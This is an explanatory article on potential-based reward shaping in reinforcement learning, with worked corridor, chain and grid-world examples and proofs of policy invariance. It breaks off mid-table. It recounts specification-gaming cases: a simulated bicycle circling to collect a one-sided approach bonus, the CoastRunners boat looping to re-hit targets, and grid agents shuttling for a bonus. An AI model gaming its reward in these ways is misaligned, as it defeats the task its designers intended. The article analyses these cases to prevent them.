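# Potential-based reward shaping, and when paying for progress equals paying for the final state

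## Rewards, potentials and the sum that cancels

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward for finishing a task often comes too rarely for the agent to learn much from it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. A known danger is that the agent may learn to collect the small rewards and neglect the task. Potential-based reward shaping is a way to avoid this. The designer gives every situation a score, called its potential, and rewards the agent at each step for the change in that score, with a correction for delay. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding these rewards to the task reward does not change which behaviour is best.

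Some designers drop the task reward and use nearly the same payments on their own, rewarding the agent only for changes in the score. These rewards can then add up to a single reward for the final state. Both results follow from one short sum in which almost all the terms cancel.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. It starts in cell 2, and its state is the cell it occupies. At each time step it takes one of two actions, left or right (a move into the wall leaves it where it is), and receives a numerical reward of 10 for reaching the dock or 0 for any other move. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in every cell".

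A task of this kind is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, also requires a state to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a flat battery could strand the robot, the state would have to include the battery's charge as well as the cell number.

An episode is one run from start to finish. In the corridor task, an episode ends at the dock, which is a terminal state. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues, 2026) defines a terminal state as one from which the agent can take no further action and so can collect no further reward. The training software may also stop the robot after, say, twenty moves, even though the robot could have continued. This is a time-limit cut-off, and the cell where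 the robot stops is not a terminal state of the task.

The return is the sum of an episode's discounted rewards. A reward that comes k steps after the first is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot that walks straight to the dock earns its 10 on the third move, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it first steps back to cell 1, it needs five moves and its return is 6.561. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and both routes return 10. Sutton and Barto give an exercise in which a maze robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement however long it trains. Every run that escapes has the same return, so the reward doesn't favour escaping quickly.

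An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the policy and the corridor.

A robot moving at random will soon reach the dock if there are only five cells, but with five thousand it might wander for a very long time without a reward, so a designer will want to give it hints. Sutton and Barto advise against putting hints in the reward, which they say should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them even if it loses the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a similar example of a soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. Potential-based shaping is an attempt to put hints into the reward in a form that cannot cause these problems.

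### The potential and the cancelling

A potential Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes it as a heuristic for how good a state is or, in tasks with a goal, how close it is to that goal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, likens it to a topography laid over the states. The number need not be a good estimate of anything. In the corridor, the obvious choice is the cell number, so Φ = 2 at the start and Φ = 5 at the dock.

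For a move from state s to state s', the shaping reward is the discounted difference γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The plain difference reward is Φ(s') − Φ(s), without the γ. The two coincide when γ = 1 and at no other value, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as the same thing. (Research on teams of agents uses the term "difference rewards" for something else again: Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, define it as an agent's own contribution to the team's score, which they measure against the score the team would have had without that agent.)

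Now let an agent make T moves, through states s_0, s_1, and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted difference rewards. The reward for each move gets the usual weight for its delay:

```
  1       × [γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)]
+ γ       × [γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)]
+ γ^2     × [γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)]
+ ...
+ γ^(T−1) × [γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]
```

Multiply out the brackets:

```
  γΦ(s_1)     − Φ(s_0)
+ γ^2 Φ(s_2)  − γΦ(s_1)
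+ γ^3 Φ(s_3)  − γ^2 Φ(s_2)
+ ...
+ γ^T Φ(s_T)  − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))
```

The first line contains +γΦ(s_1) and the second contains −γΦ(s_1). The second contains +γ^2 Φ(s_2) and the third takes it away, and so on down the column. Two terms have no partner, one from the very start and one from the very end:

```
total = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)
```

Mathematicians call this kind of cancelling telescoping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that the agent receives a state's potential on arriving there and gives it back on leaving. The last state's potential doesn't cancel, because the agent never leaves that state. The γ in front of Φ(s') makes the other potentials cancel exactly, because the agent gives each one back a step after receiving it, when rewards are discounted by another factor of γ.

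The table shows the sum worked out for two four-move routes from cell 2 to cell 4, with γ = 0.9. Route A goes back to cell 1 before going forward. Route B goes straight to cell 4, then steps back and returns.

| Move | Weight | Route A | Payment × weight | Route B | Payment × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 → 1 | −1.1 | 2 → 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 → 2 | 0.72 | 3 → 4 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2 → 3 | 0.567 | 4 → 3 | −1.053 |
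| 4 | 0.729 | 3 → 4 | 0.4374 | 3 → 4 | 0.4374 |
| Total | | | 0.6244 | | 0.6244 |

The formula gives the same figure, 0.9^4 × 4 − 2 = 0.6244. The direct route of two moves totals more, 0.81 × 4 − 2 = 1.24, because the final potential is discounted less. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare the potential to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path. They add that under discounting, as in the corridor, two finite routes must have the same length as well as the same ends for their totals to agree. Without discounting, the length does not matter, and all three routes total 4 − 2 = 2.

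Wiewiora writes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, is more careful, saying that single moves within a loop may well earn a reward but that looping cannot raise the return as a whole. This care is justified, because whether a loop yields a net gain depends on the potentials. In the corridor, the loop 2 → 3 → 2 earns 0.7 and then loses 1.08, a net loss. If we subtract 5 from every potential, so that the dock scores 0 and cell 2 scores −3, the same loop earns a net 0.57. However, the loop also delays every later reward by two steps, which cancels this gain. With these potentials, the shaping totals exactly 3 on any route from cell 2 to the dock, with or without the loop.

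### Added to the task reward, or in place of it

Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, of the two remaining terms, only the end term γ^T Φ(s_T) can influence which policy is best. The agent's actions affect where it ends up and how long it takes to get there, but not where it starts, so the starting term Φ(s_0) cannot change which policy is best.

Suppose the designer adds the shaping reward to the 10 for docking and makes the end term vanish. In a task that never ends, the term vanishes on its own if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In an episodic task, designers usually set the potential of terminal states to zero. With Φ = 0 at the dock and the cell number elsewhere, the shaping on every route from cell 2 to the dock totals −2. The direct route's return falls from 8.1 to 6.1 and the five-move route's from 6.561 to 4.561, so the gap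 between them stays the same. This is the idea behind the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which holds for any potential. A designer who scored the cells backwards would slow the robot's learning, perhaps badly, but would not change which policy is optimal.

Suppose instead that the designer removes the 10, rewards only the change in potential, and leaves the end term in. No separate task reward remains, so the objective is the potential of the last state, and any error in the potential is an error in the objective. Bahrpeyma separates rewards that replace the task reward from rewards added to it, and limits the invariance results to added rewards, unless someone proves a separate link between the replacement and the original task.

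Molinghen and colleagues train agents to guide local search, a method for hard planning problems such as finding a short tour through many cities. The program alters a solution piece by piece, and the agent chooses which kind of alteration to try next. The episode ends when no available alteration lowers the cost f. For their reward, they take the shaping formula, set the task reward to zero everywhere, set γ = 1 and use −f as the potential. This gives f(s_t) − f(s_(t+1)), the reduction in cost from the latest alteration. They rely on potential-based shaping for the guarantee that this reward fits the aim of the search. But every policy is optimal when the task reward is zero everywhere, so a theorem that preserves the optimal policies does not favour good policies over bad ones. If they had also set the final potential to zero, every episode would have totalled f(s_0), whatever the agent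 did. Their reward is sensible because the final potential stays in the sum, which makes the total f(s_0) − f(s_T), the whole reduction in cost. They also want the search to take as few steps as possible, but that total has no term for the number of steps.

Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes between using a measure as the agent's objective and using the same measure as a hint. A persistence diagram summarises the shape of a data set by plotting the scales at which features such as loops appear and disappear. Nasrin's agent edits such diagrams by adding, moving and deleting points, and J measures how far the result is from what the user wants. Without discounting, rewarding each edit with J_t − J_(t+1) gives a total of J_0 − J_T, so an agent that maximises its reward minimises the final J, provided that J_0 is fixed.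 With discounting, the terms no longer cancel exactly, and the simplest alternative Nasrin gives is a single reward at the end. If the agent needs guidance along the way, the designer can add the discounted difference of a potential, such as −J.

Plain difference rewards and a single reward of Φ(s_T) at the end of the episode rank policies identically when γ = 1, the agent cannot influence the start, and the potential depends only on the state. The last condition is needed because the intermediate potentials cancel only if each state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. The difference rewards in an episode then total Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which differs from the end-state reward by Φ(s_0), the same amount for every policy. If the start is random, the expected totals differ by the average potential of the start state, which is also the same for every policy.

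Take away the dock, let each episode last exactly four moves from cell 2, and compare three policies:

| Policy | Final cell | Sum of plain differences | End-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Right and left in turn | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always left | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Each sum equals the end-state reward minus 2, so the policies have the same order and the same gaps between them under both rewards. This also holds for policies that involve chance, because subtracting a constant from every outcome subtracts it from the average. However, rewarding differences gives the robot feedback after each move, which may well help it learn, while the end-state reward comes only after the fourth move.

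Small changes to the set-up can stop rewarding progress from being equivalent to rewarding the final state. With discounting, plain differences in potential no longer cancel exactly. Changing how episodes end can affect whether the last potential stays in the sum and whether the agent can influence when the sum stops. Rewarding rises in potential without penalizing falls removes the negative terms needed for cancellation.

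## The bicycle that rode in circles: progress paid, retreat not charged

A simulated bicycle is the standard example of what happens when a reward counts rises in potential but ignores falls. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance the bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. They point out that riding to the goal is harder than it looks, because the agent has to stay upright and steer towards the goal at the same time. An agent that has only just learned to balance is unlikely to reach a goal that far away by accident, so they gave it an extra reward for driving towards the goal.

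In their first experiments they "did not punish it for driving away", and the bicycle rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained that the reward function actually rewarded this behaviour, as quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. On each circle, the bicycle earned a bonus for approaching the goal for about half of the way round and lost nothing for moving away from it during the other half. The obvious fix is to add the missing penalty for driving away.

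In another version of the story, from the university lecture *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), the bicycle gets its extra reward for balancing, and it may circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be a different problem, because a bicycle rewarded for staying upright can collect the reward anywhere, including on a straight road away from the goal. If the reward is for approaching the goal, the bicycle has to keep coming back, because it must lose ground before it can earn anything by regaining it.

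Shaping came to reinforcement learning from behavioural psychology, and animal trainers seem to have less trouble with learners repeating an early step for its reward. In Parr's example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers, the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, changing the rewards as the dog improves. Parr doubts that it is practical to keep adjusting a robot's reward in the same way. If nobody adjusts it, the reward for the first stage stays available throughout training, and the agent can collect it repeatedly.

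### The arithmetic on a short chain

Klassen explains the fault with a bicycle on a chain of four positions, with the goal to the right of the last position. Each step has a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage movement toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step to the right except the step into the goal. The repaired version also subtracts 3 from the reward for every step to the left.

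| | Original task | 3 extra for advancing | 3 extra for advancing, 3 charged for retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One step right, then back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from the far left to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

In the original task, going forward and back lowers the total reward by 2. With the one-sided bonus, it raises the total by 1. If the episode has no time limit, there is no best policy, because the bicycle can improve on any ride to the goal by first going back and forth once more. With a limit of 1,000 steps, shuttling the whole time earns 500, against 106 for riding straight to the goal. An agent that could count its steps would earn 604 by shuttling for 996 steps and then riding to the goal, arriving on the last step.

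Once each step back carries a penalty of 3, going forward and back loses 2, as in the original task. The new rewards are differences of a potential that is 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the chain and 9 at the goal. Every ride from the far left to the goal therefore earns 9 more than in the original task, however much it wanders.

A smaller bonus would also have worked here. Parr mentions careful scaling of the rewards as a possible fix for such problems, but calls it tricky in practice. On the chain, any bonus below 2 makes shuttling lose reward overall, but only because each step carries a penalty of 1. In a task with no step penalty, shuttling gains reward with any bonus, however small.

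### What a loop earns

The one-sided bonus for a move from s to s' is max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)), which is the rise in potential if there is one and zero otherwise. Suppose the agent goes round a closed loop, so that it finishes in the state where it began. The potential finishes where it began too, so the rises along the loop must add up to the same amount as the falls. Adding the rises and the falls together, with both counted as positive, gives the total variation of the potential along the loop:

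```
rises − falls = 0
rises + falls = Σ |Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)|

so  rises = ½ Σ |Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)|
```

The agent is paid when the potential rises but not charged when it falls. Rises and falls are equal over a lap, so without discounting each lap earns half the potential's total variation. This amount is positive unless the potential is constant around the loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) prove this result in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, as part of a study of agents that navigate small grids.

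A similar calculation covers routes that don't end where they started. For any number x, max(0, x) equals ½x + ½|x|, so the bonus for a whole route is half the net change in potential plus half the total variation in potential. The first term rewards progress and the second rewards going up and down, so if two routes have the same endpoints, the one with more total variation always earns more.

We can apply this to the bicycle by assuming it earned 1 for every metre it moved closer to the goal, though the real bonus may have had a different scale or shape. On a circle of radius r around the start, its distance from the goal varies between 1,000 − r and 1,000 + r metres, so each lap earns 2r, or between 40 and 100. A lap is 2πr metres long, so circling earns 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre ridden, whatever the radius. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre, but only for 1,000 metres.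 After a little over three kilometres of circling, the bicycle has collected as much bonus as it would have earned by riding straight to the goal, and it can collect more by continuing to circle.

Discounting puts a limit on what the loop can earn. If a lap takes L steps and its bonuses, discounted to the start of the lap, come to B, then repeating the lap forever earns

```
B + γ^L B + γ^(2L) B + ... = B / (1 − γ^L)
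```

B is at most half the total variation, since any rise after the first step of the lap is discounted. The limit is therefore at most ½ Σ|ΔΦ| / (1 − γ^L), where ΔΦ is the change in potential at each step, with equality when the whole rise comes on the first step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work out the case of an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring cells. A lap takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round at each end, and one of them raises the potential by about 0.118. With γ = 0.99, the total is 0.118 / (1 − 0.99^6), or about 2.0. Reaching the goal in their task earns less than 1, and none of the agents in their 20 training runs with this bonus learned to reach it.

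Whether the loop beats the goal depends on the discount factor. On the bicycle's chain, shuttling forever from the far left is worth (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²), including the penalty for each step. With γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the one-sided bonus does not harm the optimal policy. With γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and riding to the goal about 106. A designer could therefore test the bonus at γ = 0.99, find nothing wrong, and then make shuttling the better policy by raising γ to 0.999.

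### From loops back to a potential

Plain differences of a potential sum to zero around every loop. Conversely, when γ = 1 and the agent can move around freely enough, any shaping reward that sums to zero around every loop is the difference of some potential, and the proof constructs that potential. Parr introduces potentials through this zero-sum condition and notes that a generalization of it is both sufficient and necessary for policy invariance.

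Let F(s, s') be the shaping reward for a move from s to s'. We pick any state as the reference and give it a potential of 0. For every other state s, we define Φ(s) as the sum of F along a path from the reference to s. On the repaired chain, starting from the far left, this gives 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9, the same potentials as before.

Φ(s) is well defined only if the sum is the same along every path from the reference to s. Let P and Q be two such paths, and let R be a path from s back to the reference. P followed by R is a closed loop, whose total is zero, so the total along P is minus the total along R. The same is true of Q, so P and Q have the same total.

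Extending any path to s by a single move from s to s' gives a path to s', so Φ(s') = Φ(s) + F(s, s'). Therefore F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is the plain difference reward. The same construction fails with the one-sided bonus, because the second position on the chain gets a potential of 3 if the path goes directly there, but 6 if the path goes right, left and right again.

The proof requires that the agent can reach every state from the reference, because otherwise some states would get no potential. (If the states fall into separate regions with no movement between them, each region can have its own reference.) The proof also requires that the agent can get back to the reference from every state. The agent need not be able to reverse each step, but if it has no way back, the result can be false.

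A goal that ends the episode is a common example, since the bicycle can never leave it and no loop passes through it. Suppose the bicycle can enter the goal from the north or the south, and can ride freely between the two sides. The only shaping reward is 5 for entering from the north. The shaping rewards around every loop sum to zero, but a bicycle approaching from the south may now do better by riding round to the north side. No potential produces this reward. Riding between the two sides earns nothing, so both sides would need the same potential, and then both entrances would have to earn the same amount.

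Where movement is one-way, the designer has to compare routes instead of checking loops. The construction still works if any two routes with the same start and end have the same total. Jenner and colleagues prove a version of this for γ below 1, in which they compare only routes of equal length. They require a reference state from which the agent can reach all the others and in which it can stay put for a step. They can then lengthen a shorter route to match a longer one by having the agent wait there.

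### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent instead found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

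In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the points as a shaping reward for finishing the race, and note that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy if they are not potential-based. The case resembles the bicycle, since the agent earns points for hitting a target and loses none when the target reappears. But in OpenAI's account the points were the agent's only reward, which limits how much a potential could have helped.

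Rewarding differences might have stopped the circling, depending on which quantity the designer chose. Rewarding changes in the game score would make no difference, because those changes are the points the agent was already getting. (If the state includes the score, a lap of the lagoon isn't a closed loop, since the boat comes back with more points than it left with.) A potential equal to the number of targets currently knocked down would do better. Each hit would add 1 to the reward and each reappearance would subtract 1, so circling would add nothing overall. Without discounting, though, the total would depend only on how many targets were down at the end, so finishing the race would still add no reward.

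The distance covered along the course is a more promising potential. If the boat were rewarded for increases in this distance and penalized equally for decreases, a lap of the lagoon would total zero, and the boat would get the largest total by reaching the finish line. A slow boat would get the same total as a fast one, so a designer who cared about speed would have to add something, such as a small penalty per step.

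This works only if the new reward replaces the points. If the designer kept the points and added a potential-based reward for progress, with the end of the race handled correctly, every policy's return would shift by the same amount, so circling in the lagoon would still earn more than finishing the race.

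## A grid world with a distance score: the proof that optimal policies do not change

Potential-based shaping could not have stopped the boat from circling, because it does not change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 and also tested shaping on a grid world, a square board that an agent crosses one cell at a time.

Klassen describes a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. At each step the agent tries to move north, south, east or west. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the best policy is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average. An obvious hint is to score each cell by its distance from the goal. Before using it, a designer would want to know that it cannot make a slower policy the best one.

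### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. Let R be the task reward and F the shaping reward. The agent trains on R + F. If F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, then R + F and R have the same optimal policies.

When γ is below 1, any potential on a finite set of states leaves the optimal policies unchanged (with the potential of terminal states set to zero if episodes end). With infinitely many states, the end term γ^T Φ(s_T) may not go to zero as T grows, so Jenner and colleagues require the potential to be bounded. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of an endless corridor, chooses left or right, and then keeps moving that way one cell at a time. Let Φ be 0 in the middle and everywhere to the left, and γ^(−n) in the nth cell to the right. The discounted difference is then 1 for the first step to the right and 0 for every other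 move. This reward is potential-based, but it favours going right because the potential grows as fast as the discounting shrinks it.

When γ = 1, the theorem requires two further conditions. The environment must have an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no more reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1 from any starting state. The grid world meets the second condition only because the agent's moves sometimes slip at random. If every move succeeded, an agent could push against a wall forever, and its return would be minus infinity. With random slips, even that agent eventually reaches the goal.

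The potential of the absorbing state must also be zero. When γ = 1, this is no restriction, because subtracting the same constant from every potential leaves their differences unchanged.

### Subtracting the potential

The proof uses Q-values. For an optimal policy, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E averages over the states s' that the action may lead to:

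```
Q(s,a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s',a') ]
                   a'
```

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s') and take it away again. Since Φ(s') is the same for every next action a', it can go inside the maximum:

```
Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s',a') − Φ(s')) ]

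a'
```

The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. Writing Q'(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

```
Q'(s,a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q'(s',a') ]
                        a'
```

This is the Bellman equation for the task with shaping. When γ is below 1 it has only one solution. If two tables of Q-values both satisfied it, and D were the largest difference between them, the right-hand sides could differ by at most γD, so D would have to be zero. Therefore Q' must be the table of optimal Q-values for the shaped task. (When γ = 1, adding a constant to every Q-value gives another solution, so the proof also needs the absorbing state to have a value of zero both before and after shaping.)

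Shaping thus lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same. In the corridor with the charging dock, γ is 0.9, docking gives a reward of 10, and the potential equals the cell number, except at the dock, where it is 0. Without shaping, going right from cell 3 is worth 9 and going left is worth 7.29. With shaping, going right gives an immediate reward of 0.6 and leads to cell 4, which is now worth 6, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6. Going left gives −1.2 and leads to cell 2, which is now worth 6.1, for a total of −1.2 + 0.9 × 6.1 = 4.29. Both values have fallen by 3, the potential of cell 3, so going right is still better by 1.71.

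### Every policy moves by the same amount

The proof does not depend on the agent acting optimally. For any fixed policy π, we can replace the maximum with the average over the actions that π would choose, and the same subtraction gives Q'_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − Φ(s). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write out the consequence for the policy as a whole. If J(π) is its expected return over all starting states, then

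```
J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s_0)]
```

The last term is the same for every policy, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies and the gaps between them. This matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. A policy that falls short of the best by 0.1 with shaping also falls short by 0.1 without it.

Shaping does change the percentage of the best return that a route earns. In the corridor, the five-move route earns 81% without shaping and about 75% with it, although it falls short of the best return by 1.539 in both cases. A designer who stops training once the agent earns, say, 95% of the best return should measure that percentage on the task reward alone.

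Since any potential preserves the ranking, the designer can choose one that makes learning easy. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) is the optimal value of each state, every state's optimal value after shaping is zero. In the corridor, each step right then gives a reward of zero, and a step left from cell 3 gives an immediate penalty of 1.71, equal to its long-run loss. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore act optimally. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate of them.

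### The distance score and the flags

In the grid world, the estimate comes from counting steps. If a slip is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, slips cancel out on average when no wall is near. An agent that aims for the goal then gets closer by about 0.8 cells per step. From d cells away it needs about d/0.8 steps, each costing 1. The distance here is the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns still to cross, so the potential is

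```
Φ(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8
```

Ng, Harada and Russell compared learning without shaping, with this potential, and with half of it. With no discounting, the total rewards for a single step are as follows:

| Result of the step | No shaping | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell closer | −1 | −0.375 | 0.25 |
| No movement, against a wall | −1 | −1 | −1 |
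| One cell farther away | −1 | −1.625 | −2.25 |

Without shaping, the agent gets the same reward for every step and can tell good moves from bad only after it has reached the goal or tried many alternatives. Shaping makes the difference visible immediately. At full strength, a step closer gives a positive reward, but the agent cannot gain by going back and forth, because the rewards for a step closer and a step back add up to −2 in all three columns. An agent that aims for the goal gets about 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0 per step at full strength, as expected if the potential is close to the optimal value.

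The half-strength potential ranks the cells correctly but gets the scale wrong, a likely error for a designer who has to guess. The theorem also applies to this potential, so the comparison is only about how fast the agent learns. Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

The next experiment adds four numbered flags, which the agent has to collect in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is now a poor guide, since the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. The potential instead counts the subgoals reached so far:

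```
Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t
```

Here n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 comes from treating the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. For example, if t is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag to −14, −10, −6 and −2, and reaching the goal adds the last 2. The experiment also included a more finely tuned estimate.

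The agent can collect the bonus for each flag only once, whereas the soccer agent could collect its bonus for touching the ball repeatedly. The state records which flags the agent has picked up, and the agent cannot put one back. The count n never falls, so a one-sided bonus would give the same reward here as the full difference. If the state recorded only the agent's position, no potential could depend on the number of flags collected.

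### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora showed that, for a common family of learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as a change to the learner's initial guesses. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', it makes the update

```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]
                             a'
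```

The bracket measures how far the old estimate was from what the agent has just observed, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the update corrects.

One learner receives shaping rewards and starts with some table of values. A second receives no shaping rewards but starts with the same table plus Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Suppose they have the same experiences, and their tables have changed by the same amounts so far. The second learner's estimates are then higher by Φ(s) in state s and by Φ(s') in state s'. These differences add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to its error, the term in the bracket, and the first learner's shaping reward adds exactly the same amount. The two errors are therefore equal, so both tables again change by the same amount, and this continues throughout training.

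In the corridor, suppose the shaped learner starts with a table of zeros and moves from cell 2 to cell 3. Its error is the shaping reward, 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The unshaped learner starts with a value of 2 for both actions in cell 2 and a value of 3 for both actions in cell 3. It gets no reward for the same move, but its error is also 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7.

The two learners also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. The usual methods meet this condition, such as taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so with occasional random moves, or softmax, which gives actions with higher values a higher probability. A learner that chose actions with probability proportional to their Q-values would not meet it, since adding 100 to every value would make its choices almost uniform.

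Wiewiora extends the result to other methods that update estimates in a similar way. When the states are discrete, he recommends setting the table's initial values instead of adding shaping rewards. He suggests that shaping may still help with continuous states, because the learner then has no table with a separate value for each state.

The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In deterministic tasks with a goal, a learner finds the goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions if its initial values are too high, but may need exponential time if they are too low. High initial values encourage exploration because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, which makes the untried ones look better.

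The grid world's moves are not deterministic, but the same reasoning gives a rough guide to the strength of the hint. Since every step gives a reward of −1, the true values are negative, and a table that starts at zero is too optimistic everywhere. Half-strength shaping amounts to starting about halfway between zero and the true values, which is still optimistic. Full-strength shaping starts the table close to the true values. Doubling the potential would make the initial values too low. The best policy would stay the same, but the agent might take much longer to find it.

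### When other shaping rewards mislead

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward is not the discounted difference of any potential, adding it leads to a suboptimal policy for some choice of task reward and dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another). It may still not mislead the agent in the task the designer has in mind.

For a small example, let an agent start at A and reach D in two moves, going through either B or C. The shaping reward is 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for every other move. No potential produces this reward, since the two routes have the same start, end and length, and any potential would give both the same total, γ^2 Φ(D) − Φ(A). Whether the bonus does harm depends on the task reward:

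| Task reward | Task return through B and C | Return with the bonus | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for A → B | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | Still B |
| 2 for A → C | 0 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Still C |
| 0.5 for A → C | 0 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | Changes from C to B |

The bonus changes which policy is best only if C is better than B by less than the bonus. In the first row, adding the bonus doubles the task reward, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best. This does not contradict the converse, which is about bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged for every task reward, because this bonus fails for the task reward in the last row.

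Whether a bonus is harmless also depends on the dynamics. If a gust of wind decides whether the agent goes through B or C, the agent has no choice, and the bonus is harmless under any task reward. A designer who knows something about the dynamics might therefore hope to use bonuses that are not potential-based. In the original converse, the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. On a grid, the designer knows that the agent moves only between neighbouring cells, even if the designer doesn't know exactly where the walls are.

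Jenner and colleagues show that this kind of knowledge often does not help. They represent it as a graph of the moves that might be possible. Their condition is that whenever the agent might go from a state to either of two next states, the designer cannot rule out that different actions lead to each. Under this condition, and with γ below 1 in a task that never ends, bounded potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is safe for every task reward and all the dynamics the graph allows. The condition holds on a grid with unknown walls, but fails if the designer knows that only the wind determines whether the agent goes to B or C. They leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

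### Changes that are safe in one known task

If the designer knows the dynamics exactly, many more changes to the reward are safe. Skalse and colleagues catalogue them for finite tasks with γ below 1. They study reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, which raises the question of whether the differences between them matter.

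One such change, called S'-redistribution, depends on chance. Suppose an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, with zero reward either way. If the designer changes the rewards to 5 for one cell and −5 for the other, the action's average reward is still zero, so no Q-value changes. Potential-based shaping does change the Q-values, but it preserves the differences between them in each state.

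For each property of a task, Skalse and colleagues identify exactly which changes preserve it:

| Property to preserve | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The Q-values | S'-redistribution |
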